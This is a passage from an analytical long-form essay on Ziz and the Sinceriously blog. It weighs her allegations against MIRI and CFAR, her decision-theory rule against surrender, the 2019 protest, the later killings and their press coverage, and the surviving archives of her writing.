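In *Net Negative*, Ziz's evidence for discrimination is mostly the way Salamon questioned her. She says that Salamon pressed her about her sexuality and her wish to transition in ways that suggested Ziz was a deluded man. Ziz wasn't sure that Salamon believed this, and wondered whether she was just testing a theory. Ziz also says that a conversation about how much she suffered from having decided not to transition had lowered Salamon's opinion of her. But she reports Salamon saying that Ziz should transition, and might take a year off to do it.

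In the comments, Ziz extends the charge to "much of the community at large" and says that other discrimination, which she would describe in a later post, had fully convinced her. CFAR gives a different explanation for excluding her: Salamon tried to keep her out of a fellowship because of strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, a committee overruled Salamon, and CFAR stopped inviting Ziz after more of its staff raised concerns. Ziz may well have faced prejudice in those conversations. To show that the organisations discriminated, she would need to compare how they treated trans women with how they treated others who behaved similarly, and *Net Negative* has no such comparison.

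The allegation about money goes back to miricult.com. A former MIRI employee had accused the organisation's leaders of statutory rape and of covering it up, and Ziz alleged that this was true and that MIRI had paid to bury it. In 2016 she was 95% or 98% sure that the website's claims were false. Then Salamon asked very cautiously what Ziz would do if they were true, and part of Ziz took her tone for a confession. The highest probability Ziz would state for the claims being true was 10%. A rise from 5% to 10% implies that she thought the tone was about twice as likely if the claims were true as if they were false, and a rise from 2% implies more than five times as likely. But Salamon already feared that Ziz might cause a scandal, so one would expect her to ask cautiously even if the claims were false.

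Ziz writes that several people involved, or acquainted with those involved, later told her the story was true. She also claims that others heard a confession from a second MIRI leader. When a reader asked for the bare facts, she answered that "accounts conflict and come from varying degrees of untrustworthy people", and that she had published everything of note she had.

Another reader argued that the alleged confession made little sense, because it would mean Salamon had worked hard to hide a secret and then revealed it to someone she considered likely to cause drama. The same reader noted that the supposed investigations had led to no known trial or conviction in five years. Ziz replied that Salamon was enjoying her power and not acting rationally, that people often can't see betrayal by institutions they depend on, and that the police don't reliably investigate. These points could explain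 why a real cover-up stayed hidden, but they aren't evidence that one took place.

In the 2026 comments on Danielson's post, a defender of MIRI agreed that it had paid the man but disputed the reason. According to this commenter, who was not replying officially for MIRI, the man had harassed its staff for more than six months, impersonated them and sent police to their homes at night, and MIRI paid him a fairly small sum to stop. The commenter said the accusation was false and part of this campaign, and remembered working out from MIRI's tax filings that the sum was between $20,000 and $60,000. Both sides therefore accept that MIRI paid, and since it is a charity that lives on donations, the money came from donors. The underlying crime remains an unproven allegation, and nobody in these discussions cites a criminal charge.

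Ziz's complaint about animals is a disagreement about values. She feared that an AI built to carry out human wishes would preserve or spread the treatment of farm animals, since most people accept it. She recalls that when she compared babies to animals, rationalists told her that eating human babies would be fine if they weren't somebody else's property. She was also alarmed that Yudkowsky seemed to use "sentient", which usually means able to feel, for beings with something like human intelligence. Salamon told her that they probably had the same values, and said that she had been a vegetarian herself but had more energy for her work when she ate meat.

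The best reply to Ziz's objection to MIRI's plan comes from her own view of moral progress. She thought such progress was entirely predictable, and pointed out that Bentham had foreseen most of it, including concern for animals. (*The Zizians* calls her a follower of Bentham, which she denies because she never thought pleasure was all that mattered.) If anyone who honestly tries can work out that animals count, then an AI acting on what people would want after careful thought should count them too. Ziz could answer that most people have nongood cores and that no amount of thought would change what they want. Her objection would then depend on her theory of cores, which has much less support than the claim that animals suffer.

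### Never giving in

During the workshop, Ziz warned Salamon that she would retaliate if Salamon used what Ziz had told her in confidence to push her out of the community. Ziz said she would probably write a LessWrong post saying that Salamon thought Ziz would be bad for the world because she was trans. Part of Ziz was shocked: "Did I just threaten to falsely social justice someone?" The rest of her thought deterrence was necessary, because right would always lose if doing right always meant surrendering.

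The idea has a respectable source in functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed at MIRI, and in its predecessor, timeless decision theory. Under these theories, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the second box. Taking both seems to gain you $1,000, because the contents are already fixed when you choose, but people who reason this way find the closed box empty. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the closed box.

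Threats can work the same way. Suppose someone demands 10 from you. If you refuse, they can carry out a threat that makes you lose 50 and them lose 5. Once they've made the threat, giving in looks sensible, because you lose 10 instead of 50. But the threat is only worth making if they think there's more than a one in three chance you'll give in. If they know you always refuse, they'll leave you alone and you'll lose nothing.

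People who could threaten you may not know that you would refuse. Suppose they would all threaten you if you were the kind of person who gives in, and you would lose 10 each time you gave in. If you always refuse, some of them foresee it and leave you alone, and the rest make the threat and carry it out.

| The other side | Share who stay away if you always refuse | Average loss if you always refuse | Average loss if you give in |
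| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usually foresees the refusal | 90% | 5 | 10 |
| Often fails to foresee it | 50% | 25 | 10 |
| Gains from a fight anyway | 0% | 50 | 10 |

With these numbers, refusing is better only if more than 80% of them stay away. In the last row, the other side is so strong that it gains slightly from fighting, perhaps by frightening others. It will make the threat whatever it predicts, so refusing doesn't protect you even if it predicts your refusal perfectly.

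Functional decision theory recommends whichever of the two policies has the better results, which means refusing in the first row and surrendering in the other two. According to *The Zizians*, Ziz's circle held that surrender is never valid. The critic objects that they applied the rule without considering how strong the other side was, and that people who can't do their opponents serious harm in a fight will end up in jail or dead.

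Their phrase "collapse the timeline" may show where the reasoning went wrong. If a perfect predictor would never threaten someone who refuses, refusing can seem to make the threat impossible. But when the other party is an ordinary person who can only guess, the refuser does face the threat, and then loses 50. Ziz writes that when she does decision theory, she imagines living through both futures, first the one she will prevent and then the true one. This prepares her emotionally to refuse, but it could also make a real loss feel like part of the imagined future.

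A defender could say that one visible refusal protects you later. In the example, you lose 40 more by refusing than by giving in, so you come out ahead if the refusal prevents more than four later demands of 10. But this works only if other people see and understand the refusal, and you are in a condition to benefit.

Ziz also had an argument that didn't depend on deterrence. Before publishing her charges, she considered that Salamon might "eliminate" her as a threat, and asked whether other good people would suffer the same if everyone stayed silent out of fear. She decided it was better for someone to take the risk. A person can reasonably accept a loss for others' sake, but this argument requires the charges to be true, and firmness doesn't help establish whether they are. Ziz praised principles that one keeps "although the universe screams you're wrong", but people who keep such principles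 are sometimes wrong.

The MIRI payment led to the same dispute. One commenter on Danielson's post thought it damning that an organisation so interested in this kind of decision theory had given in to blackmail. The defender answered that the man could have earned hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in the technology industry. At $200,000 a year, six months of his time was worth $100,000, which was more than the highest estimate of the payment, so nobody who heard about it would want to copy him. This is a sound policy if the figures are right and he could have had such a job. Even then, MIRI's people had seemed to promise never to pay at all, and others are less likely to believe that promise next time if it had unstated exceptions.

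### The protest and the plea

In November 2019 Ziz, Danielson and others, wearing masks and black robes, went to the venue of CFAR's alumni reunion at Camp Meeker in Sonoma County, California. *The Zizians* says that there were five protesters, and that police arrested four and released the fifth without charges. Danielson mentions only four people.

Danielson describes a "peaceful but annoying" protest where she planned to give talks on psychology, living off the grid in vehicles, and how the community could do better on AI. She says someone falsely reported a firearm and police immediately arrived in force. She alleges that police sexually assaulted and tortured her, and says she has filed a lawsuit. She also says that community members harassed the protesters afterwards and sent death threats.

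In a LessWrong discussion of *My Journey to the Dark Side*, someone on the other side who was driving to the reunion that day recalled that the group had chained a vehicle across the entrance road while a class of fifth-graders was still at the site. The venue's staff called the police, who treated it as a possible school shooting and searched for bombs. About a hundred people on their way there got an email telling them not to come. A commenter on Danielson's post says the protesters also emailed more than a hundred people that day, in a message that twice included the words "If you do not want to die". According to the flyer for the event, good would "punish all those who would build" hell. *The Zizians* takes this to mean people who work towards advanced AI without being vegan.

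The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. The protesters were unarmed, as Danielson says. Staff who saw masked people blocking the entrance road while children were on the site also had reason to call the police, whether or not anyone wrongly mentioned a gun. The commenter thought the fear of a shooter came from the camp's staff, which would make the report a mistake rather than a plot by CFAR.

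Witnesses told *The Zizians* that the protesters screamed at the officers surrounding them. The critic suspects that the rule against surrender played a part, but calls this speculation. If it did, the protesters applied the rule to the kind of opponent in the bottom row of the table, since armed police with a helicopter would not leave just because five people refused to give in.

The case lasted more than six years for Danielson. She stayed away for part of that time because, she says, she feared for her life. In 2026 she wrote that the case had come down to a misdemeanour and that the two most serious charges had proved too baseless to bring to trial. She had just pleaded no contest (accepting a conviction without admitting guilt) to trespassing, conspiracy, wearing a mask and resisting arrest. She regretted her actions but maintained that she had not broken the law, and called the plea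 "an acceptable resolution".

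## How readers found the blog and where its text survives, 2019–2026

The protesters' email to people attending CFAR's 2019 reunion linked to Ziz's blog. A commenter on Danielson's 2026 post remembers the links leading to many long posts that were hard to read. Police were searching the venue at the time, so the recipients had little reason to read the posts charitably.

The next month a LessWrong moderator deleted six comments by Ziz and Danielson and banned them for three months. The moderator gave their record of aggressive behaviour as the reason and declined to judge their allegations against CFAR. Danielson also recalls losing access to meetups, a Facebook group and a Discord server.

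### The critic's site

Someone in the rationalist community then published the site *The Zizians* anonymously, coining the name and calling the group a cult. The site was much easier to read than the blog because the critic defined the main terms in a sentence or two, while Ziz's posts depend on vocabulary from earlier ones, so a newcomer had to read several to follow one. But people who started with the site learned Ziz's ideas from someone who was warning them against her, and some of the allegations came from unnamed witnesses.

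Danielson says two people later admitted they were behind the site. Danielson also says that the cult accusation began in bad faith, and that the group was like other rationalist friend groups, with its own jargon, strange ideas and a shared project of building vehicles to live in. A commenter who had been in overlapping online circles replied that people were already calling the group a violent cult in 2020 or 2021, before any of the killings.

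The later deaths suggest that these critics had noticed something real, but the group may also have changed. Danielson says that harassment, death threats and abuse in jail after the protest left Ziz unable to imagine trusting anyone except some vegans. If so, calling the group a cult may have helped to make it more like one.

### Readers on LessWrong

A reader who took the blog seriously wrote the LessWrong post named after "My Journey to the Dark Side". The post compares how Ziz saw humanity, because people farm animals for meat, to how the humans in Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* see aliens who eat their own children.

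People who followed the post's links reacted very differently. One commenter, who had just begun to face gender dysphoria after repressing it for about 15 years, described "a full cognitive assault" and resolved never to open the blog again, but thought this reaction was mostly due to their own troubles. Another found the post about Pasek incoherent and was unmoved by it. A third was extremely critical of the group but had independently reached a similar distinction between a core self and the story people tell about themselves.

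One commenter doubted that Ziz's fear about farm animals made sense on its own terms. If advanced AI goes well, there should be easier ways to produce meat than raising and killing animals, and hardly anyone would insist on the suffering, so factory farming could end without people becoming kinder. Another commenter predicted that farming lobbies would resist by making "real meat" a matter of identity. That could slow the change, but once the alternative was cheaper and tasted the same, only a very stubborn preference for real meat would keep farms going.

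In 2023 another LessWrong post alerted the community to Ziz, and its comments introduced her writing to people who had never read the blog. When someone asked who she was, the reply linked to *The Zizians*, with a note that it might be biased, and quoted the blog's instruction to reject morality and its advice to aim for "lawful evil".

A commenter worried that these quotations could backfire. Someone who expects a cartoon villain and finds the blog more reasonable than that may decide its ideas have some merit, then gradually come to take them too seriously. Critics therefore have good reason to describe the ideas accurately, even if they only want to keep people away from them.

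Another reader could not see the danger. This reader thought the blog's few sensible passages restated what others had written, and the rest was so obviously mad that the interesting question was why anyone believed it. One answer was that Ziz's jargon works like the typos in spam email, which drive away people who would never fall for the scam and leave the susceptible ones. Her jargon may well have this effect, but that doesn't mean she intended it. She talked much the same way to Danielson in private, where she had nobody to filter out.

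When LessWrong later reviewed its posts from 2023, a reader praised the alert but saw little reason for anyone to read it in 2025 or afterwards "unless Ziz gets back in the news".

### The killings and the press

Six people died between November 2022 and January 2025. Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, shot Emma Borhanian, an associate of Ziz, during what he said was a group attack on him. In December 2022 someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death, and three days later a border agent, David Maland, and another associate of Ziz, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in a shootout in Vermont. No prosecutor has charged Ziz (LaSota) with any of these killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing firearms as a fugitive, and Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self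 in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported in November that she would act as her own lawyer. Newsday also lists state charges in Maryland for trespassing and for gun and drug possession, and a charge of obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths. In June 2026, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, prosecutors charged the Zajkos' daughter, Michelle, with murdering them. She had earlier written, "I did not murder my parents," in a letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

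The Vermont shootout brought the blog a general audience. Eleven days later, the newsletter writer Max Read published *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* (2025), an essay of about 4,700 words on the Zizians and on why rationalism produces so many cult-like groups. He had spent the week reading forums and "tediously knotty prose", and he described the group as a cult "implicated in at least six murders".

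That count is misleading because Lind shot Borhanian and Border Patrol shot Bauckholt, so people in the group killed at most four of the six. California law does allow prosecutors to treat Borhanian's death as murder by the people who allegedly attacked Lind with her, because their attack provoked the shooting. "Six homicides", the phrase in VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026), is more accurate, since a homicide is any killing of one person by another.

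Wired published a long account in February 2025, and the New York Times published another that July. Both included Ziz's side as well as her critics'. Wired reported her charges against MIRI and CFAR, and an anonymous rationalist's claim that the sleep practice caused Pasek's death. The Times reported the claim in her writings that trans women's minds make them uniquely suited to AI safety research, and Salamon's comparison of the group's beliefs to those of a doomsday cult.

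Danielson complains that most of the press has repeated claims from the critic's site as fact. The complaint may be fair for some of the coverage, but Wired attributed its most serious claim about the sleep practice. The site also influenced nearly all the coverage more subtly, because even reporters who were careful about its allegations used the name that originated there.

### Who counts as a Zizian

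Newsday quotes a statement that LaSota "eschews the term Zizian". People use the term for those who lived or worked with her, for suspects in the killings, and sometimes for anyone who likes the blog. VTDigger calls the group "loosely connected", so people can easily disagree about who belongs to it.

One LessWrong commenter expected no more violence connected with Ziz, unless one counted attacks on AI companies by people who merely happened to have read Sinceriously. When someone else wondered whether she had inspired recent attackers of AI companies, another commenter thought it extremely implausible. Several of the suspects opposed transhumanism (the hope of transforming human beings through technology), which Ziz supported.

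WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reports on seven defendants. Nobody knows how many people have read the blog, but if 1,000 have read a good part of it, at least 99.3% of them face no charges, even if all seven defendants are among them. Seven in a thousand would still be a lot, but the defendants also had personal ties that most readers never had, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the writing from that of those ties.

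Readers also disagreed about which of Ziz's ideas could have contributed to the violence. One suggested a combination of her views on farm animals and her commitment to escalate every conflict all the way. Another objected that none of the victims worked in factory farming. The first reader could answer that someone with that commitment would also escalate a dispute over rent, and Lind was suing the group for back rent at the time of the attack on him. But prosecutors allege that Lind's killer wanted to stop him from testifying, and someone could have that motive without holding any particular view of decision theory.

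### Whether to discuss the ideas

The person accused of killing Lind dictated a 1,500-word letter from jail, addressed to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

If killing someone gets a writer more readers, writers who badly want readers have one more reason to kill. This is a strong argument against reading a statement someone issues after a crime. It is weaker against the posts on Sinceriously, because Ziz published them years before the first killing and faces no charge over any post. It still has some force if the killers wanted people to read her, since the deaths brought her a much larger audience.

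A commenter on Danielson's post argued the opposite, that when someone is badly wrong about something with enormous stakes, talking to her becomes more important because the conversation might show her the mistake. Silence also leaves newcomers to find the ideas on their own. But open discussion corrects mistakes only if people who disagree feel safe saying so. The LessWrong moderator who replied to Danielson did not feel safe, and wrote that they were afraid someone might now come to murder them in their sleep.

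The moderator left Danielson's post up because it contained information about events that had affected the community, but thought its framing was misleading and barred Danielson from posting on other subjects. The moderator predicted that readers would learn more in private conversations with people they trusted. Relying on private conversations may protect the participants, but it leaves out anyone without such friends, and isolated readers are probably most at risk.

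Some commenters looked for a rule to separate a person's ideas from their crimes. One had previously argued that LessWrong should accept letters from murderers in asylums, citing William Minor, who killed a man in London in 1872 and later sent thousands of quotations to the *Oxford English Dictionary* from an asylum. Minor was paranoid about the Irish but reliable about words, so an editor could use his quotations and reject anything he wrote about the Irish.

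LessWrong readers already treat Pasek's guides to mental techniques in this way. Several recommend them, and one says a guide to noticing one's own thinking is among the most useful things they have tried. However, people also ask whether advice from someone who died by suicide is safe. Ziz's writing is harder to divide like this. The arithmetic of Trent's apples and berries has nothing to do with violence, but her account of who can achieve fusion and her views about whom to trust both depend on her theory of cores. Another commenter expected LessWrong to restrict even her writing on psychology if she sent it from prison.

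### Danielson's defence

Danielson, who prefers they/them pronouns, wrote in 2026 that the killings contradict Ziz's beliefs as Danielson understood them. They remember Ziz as too cautious to act fully on an idea she still had doubts about. Danielson suspects that Ziz was the moderate in her circle after they left, and that others misapplied her philosophy. They say her hardest positions concerned a very small number of people who openly wanted to destroy the world.

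They knew her well, but they parted from her in March 2022, eight months before the attack on Lind, and say they have had no contact since. Their account is therefore good evidence about Ziz during her time on the boats, but much weaker evidence about her later on. They also concede that after the protest, Ziz came to mostly believe that any moral flaw was a sign of eventual total commitment to evil. Since nearly everyone has moral flaws, this belief would make violence much easier to justify. The defence therefore depends more on her caution in acting on her beliefs than on the beliefs themselves.

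Critics responded with quotes from her, including the line "Don't trust anyone over 30 with a kill count of 0". Another commenter pointed out that she wrote it only in 2022, so it can't show what the protesters intended in 2019. It is still evidence against describing her as a moderate by 2022.

The same critic cited her statement that the world would be better if Nakam had succeeded. Nakam was a group of Jewish survivors who planned to poison millions of Germans after the Second World War in revenge for the Holocaust. Danielson replied that she would have preferred fair trials. The critic first called this a contradiction, since the Nuremberg trials did take place. The critic then accepted that she might have wanted far more extensive trials, but still thought that anyone who preferred a genocide to the actual trials was unlikely to restrain a violent group.

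Somebody else thought the argument proved too much, since many rationalists would divert a trolley to kill one person instead of five, yet nobody expects them to murder an acquaintance for his organs. Views about extreme cases do predict everyday behaviour poorly, but the line about the kill count is a standard for judging real people.

The most thorough reply came from a reader who had taken notes while going through the blog. This reader reported that Ziz, in later comments, called the alternative to good "cancer" and described people's moral orientation as a choice made in "logical time", before the history we live in. The reader also pointed to a post by one of Ziz's discussion partners that defended lethal opposition to people it called evil, and to Ziz's delighted comment that she finally had an equal. The reader argued that if some people are permanently evil and one must never back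 down from them, Ziz's ideas could justify killing people who posed no immediate threat.

A violent reading of Ziz's writing therefore doesn't require much distortion. That doesn't show she planned or approved any of the killings, and the reader called her involvement plausible rather than proven.

Critics also questioned Danielson's own story. Police had reportedly seen Danielson at Lind's property on the day of the 2022 attack. Danielson says they were on the other side of the country and have records to show it, and that Vallejo police have confirmed they weren't there. They acknowledge an arrest record in their name from a few days later, but guess that someone else gave police the name.

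Ziz may have rejected the defence herself. A commenter linked to a text called "One more callout post" and claimed to have verified that she wrote it in response to Danielson. Others asked how, since she was in jail. The writer accuses Danielson of once trying to make her "kill half of my brain" as a punishment. If Ziz wrote it, she remembers the end of the friendship very differently from Danielson.

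### The surviving copies

By the time of this argument the original site was down, so the critic who quoted the Nakam remark had to send readers to another page to check it. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has copies of the blog saved in February 2023. Another copy, called "sinceriously", is hosted on Cloudflare Pages, but it is unclear who maintains it.

The surviving text includes the early posts on motivation and coordination, long autobiographical posts such as *Net Negative*, and comments. Ziz retracted parts of *Justice* in its comments and answered questions about the alleged confession in those on *Net Negative*, so a copy of the posts alone would leave out some of her corrections and much of her evidence.

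The 2023 captures predate the press coverage of 2025, so they are the better check on whether anyone has since altered a passage. But they don't show the blog as it was in 2019, because Ziz and others kept commenting for years. Anyone using a comment to explain an earlier event needs to check the comment's date, not the post's.

Some links in the later comments point to a post called "the multiverse", which no archive will have because Ziz never published it. According to a commenter, she added the links in advance, to work once the post was up. The missing post may be why her remarks about logical time are hard to follow.

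Other material survived because Ziz kept it. She posted a PDF of Pasek's blog on her site, and at least one reader has saved a copy of that too. Danielson remembers Ziz also posting a screenshot of a death threat, but had trouble finding it in 2026.

Danielson says that Michelle Zajko, who later became an associate of Ziz, admitted writing most of the anonymous comments from around the time of the protest as part of a harassment campaign. Danielson says she also admitted sending the death threat that frightened them most, and encouraging one of the people behind the critical site to fear Ziz. This account of Zajko's admissions is secondhand. When a commenter asked why someone so hostile would end up living with Ziz, no one in the thread explained.

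If Danielson is right, far fewer strangers had turned against Ziz than the comments suggest. Suppose one person wrote six of ten anonymous comments attacking her. At most five people were involved, but Ziz, reading the comments as they came in, might reasonably have thought there were ten.
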